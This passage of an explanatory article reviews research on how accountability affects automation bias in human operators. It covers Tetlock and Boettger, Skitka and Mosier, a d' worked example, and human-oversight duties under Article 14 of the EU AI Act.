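| Hours of study and contradictory evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant details moved students' predictions 45% of the way back to the average when answers were confidential and 82% when students were accountable. Fear of making an extreme prediction cannot explain the difference, because accountable students made slightly more extreme predictions when they had only the hours of study, or the hours plus supporting evidence.

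People held accountable seem to have tried harder to use everything they read. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months was emotionally unstable and therefore likely to do badly. Another took occasional sport as a sign of energy and so expected good grades. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability led people to use more information without making them better at judging what was useful.

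*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found that accountability reduced it. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared when they were accountable. Accountability may have helped students correct the less reliable aid's mistakes, though the difference would also disappear if accountability made students use the more reliable aid less well.

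The results for professional pilots are weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. This correlation therefore does not show that managers can produce the same benefit by demanding explanations.

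The two sets of findings are compatible if accountability makes people consider more of the available evidence. In automation bias, people rely on the aid and neglect other evidence that is often valid, such as a gauge, so considering more evidence should help. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, using the additional details did harm because they were worthless. Accountable students also made more use of additional evidence when it was useful.

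Suppose an operator starts with an alarm with a d' of 2 and then, under pressure to justify each decision, also considers other cues. If the cues are independent and the operator weights them equally, the effect depends on which cues the operator adds.

| Cues used | d' |
|---|---|
| Alarm only | 2.00 |
| Alarm and an irrelevant cue | 1.41 |
| Alarm and a gauge with a d' of 2 | 2.83 |
| Alarm, gauge and irrelevant cue | 2.31 |

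In this example, accountability helps overall if it leads operators to use both the gauge and the irrelevant cue, but it helps more if the irrelevant cue has been removed. A plant should therefore remove or separate irrelevant items before it asks operators to justify their decisions. This explanation fits the results but still needs a direct test. An experiment could vary accountability in a monitoring task and give some participants extra valid gauges and others irrelevant ones.

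Operators' expectations of the person who will question them may also matter. According to Tetlock and Boettger, accountability encourages careful thought when people do not know the audience's opinions and learn, before seeing the evidence, that they must justify themselves. An operator who knows that the manager dislikes needless shutdowns may simply give the answer the manager expects.

Accountability can also discourage people from relying on automation that is better than they are. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that users of very capable systems may interfere more than necessary and worsen the overall result. Managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system.

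### What does EU law require?

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Providers must design and supply these systems so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 14 does not require proof that overseers' decisions are free of this bias.

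The students in Skitka's third group had roughly this awareness of automation bias, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of 6 false recommendations. They also missed unannounced events about as often as the other groups. A provider who only adds a warning about automation bias to the manual should probably expect even less benefit. Testing overseers with planted errors, including some that trigger no alarm, would show whether they can find such errors.

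The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).
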